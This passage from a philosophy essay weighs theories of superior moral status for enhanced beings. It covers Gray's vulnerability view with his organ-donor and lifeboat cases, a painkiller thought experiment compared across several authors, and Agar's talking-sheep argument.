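Gray bases his prediction on existing medical research. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain to treat some movement and psychiatric disorders. In animal experiments, researchers can control genetically altered nerve cells with light. Gray imagines a network of light fibres throughout the brain, which someone could use to choose a mood or turn down pain and fear. He accepts that this is a long way off. A being with such control would suffer much less from illness, insults or boredom than we do. Gray holds that a being's moral status depends on its vulnerability, so this being would have a lower status than we do.

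In Gray's first example, a patient needs an organ, and two otherwise identical hospitals have willing donors, but only one hospital uses anaesthetics. It is better to take the organ from the donor who will have an anaesthetic. Gray thinks we should likewise prefer an enhanced donor, because she could block her own pain. In his second example, passengers are leaving a sinking ship. Gray would put enhanced passengers last in line for the lifeboats, because they could switch off their fear of drowning and the pain of the freezing water.

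Gray's hospital example works against him. The anaesthetic doesn't lower the donor's moral status, even temporarily. We choose her because the operation will hurt her less. A unitarian would make the same choice, so the example gives no reason to think vulnerability determines status. The lifeboat case has the same problem, and it also leaves out most of the harm of drowning, since a calm passenger loses the rest of her life just as a frightened one does. Gray replies in effect that enhanced people will have experienced more by the same age, and so have had more of their fair share of life. But they may also have more to look forward to.

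Gray's view might seem to rank animals above people, since animals are more vulnerable in many ways. He answers that their inner lives are probably less rich than ours and that they probably can't feel the deepest kinds of sadness and loss. If animals turned out to suffer more than we do, he adds, it would be better to raise their status than to keep treating them as we do now. But he also says that enhanced beings might have a more valuable inner life than people. If a richer inner life helps people outrank animals, he needs to explain why it doesn't help enhanced beings outrank people. He can say that a richer inner life matters only when it makes a being easier to hurt, but then a person who learned to bear grief calmly would seem to lose some protection. Gray tries to avoid this by requiring a large change in many kinds of vulnerability at once before a being's status changes.

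### One painkiller and two headaches

Pain is a cleaner test than death. Suppose a person and a radically enhanced being have equally bad headaches that will have no other effects, and there is only one painkiller left. The being is cleverer and more autonomous than any human. It is usually good at controlling its feelings, but today it is not.

| View | Who should get the painkiller? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
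| Kagan | The enhanced being, if it is on a higher level | The same pain counts for more |
| DeGrazia's Interests Model | Neither has priority | Equal pains count equally |
| Buchanan | Neither has priority | Both are persons |
| Terrill | Probably the enhanced being | A higher status calls for better treatment |
| Gray | Probably the person | The person is generally more vulnerable |

None of these authors discusses this case, so the answers are only what their views seem to imply. (If the enhanced being could switch off its headache, they could all agree to give the painkiller to the person.)

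They disagree about which features affect moral status and how, and learning more about the enhanced being wouldn't settle that. They all have the same functional description of the being, and nothing in it is hard to understand, so the disagreement doesn't arise because some of them know more than others.

Clarke and Savulescu list six capacities that different philosophers have treated as necessary for full moral status, or at least important to it, including the ability to will, to care about things, and to take part in communal relationships. Each capacity suggests a different kind of superior being, such as one that cares more deeply than we do or one that lives in closer communities. Familiar terms therefore give us several possible criteria for a higher status, but no agreed reason to choose among them.

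They do let readers argue about the choice. Readers can see that an anaesthetic doesn't lower anyone's status, or that Terrill's argument depends on what he means by "rudimentary". If someone claimed a higher status because of Schwitzgebel's "unknown property Z", which people can neither possess nor imagine, readers would have nothing comparable to examine.

### Agar's possible reply

Clarke and Savulescu agree with Agar that the limits of our imagination don't rule out a moral status higher than ours. Agar could add that the recent accounts don't test his thesis, because they describe larger moral claims of a kind we already know.

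The talking sheep illustrates this reply. Asked to describe a being with stronger moral claims than its own, it might imagine a sheep that lived for two hundred years and enjoyed grass ten times as much. It could explain why killing such a sheep would be worse than killing an ordinary one, and it might be right. But it would have said nothing about promises, excuses or blame, and imagining better sheep would never lead it to the idea of a person. People who describe happier or longer-lived minds may be making the same mistake.

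This is a good answer to Shulman and Bostrom's account of super-beneficiaries, who needn't have a higher status. It works less well against Kagan, whose superior beings would have a higher status and could have it because they were more autonomous than people. If Agar accepts this as a description of a status above personhood, he has to limit his thesis to statuses that depend on entirely new kinds of capacity. He could instead say that nobody without such great autonomy can properly understand why it matters. But Kagan would give the same reason for ranking superior beings above people as for ranking people above dogs, and people can follow that reason without any new capacity.

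Limiting the thesis would also weaken Agar's evidence that there is something we cannot describe. He infers by induction that there is a further level of moral status beyond those people already recognise. This doesn't show that the further level would rest on a new kind of capacity, so Kagan's superior beings could occupy it.
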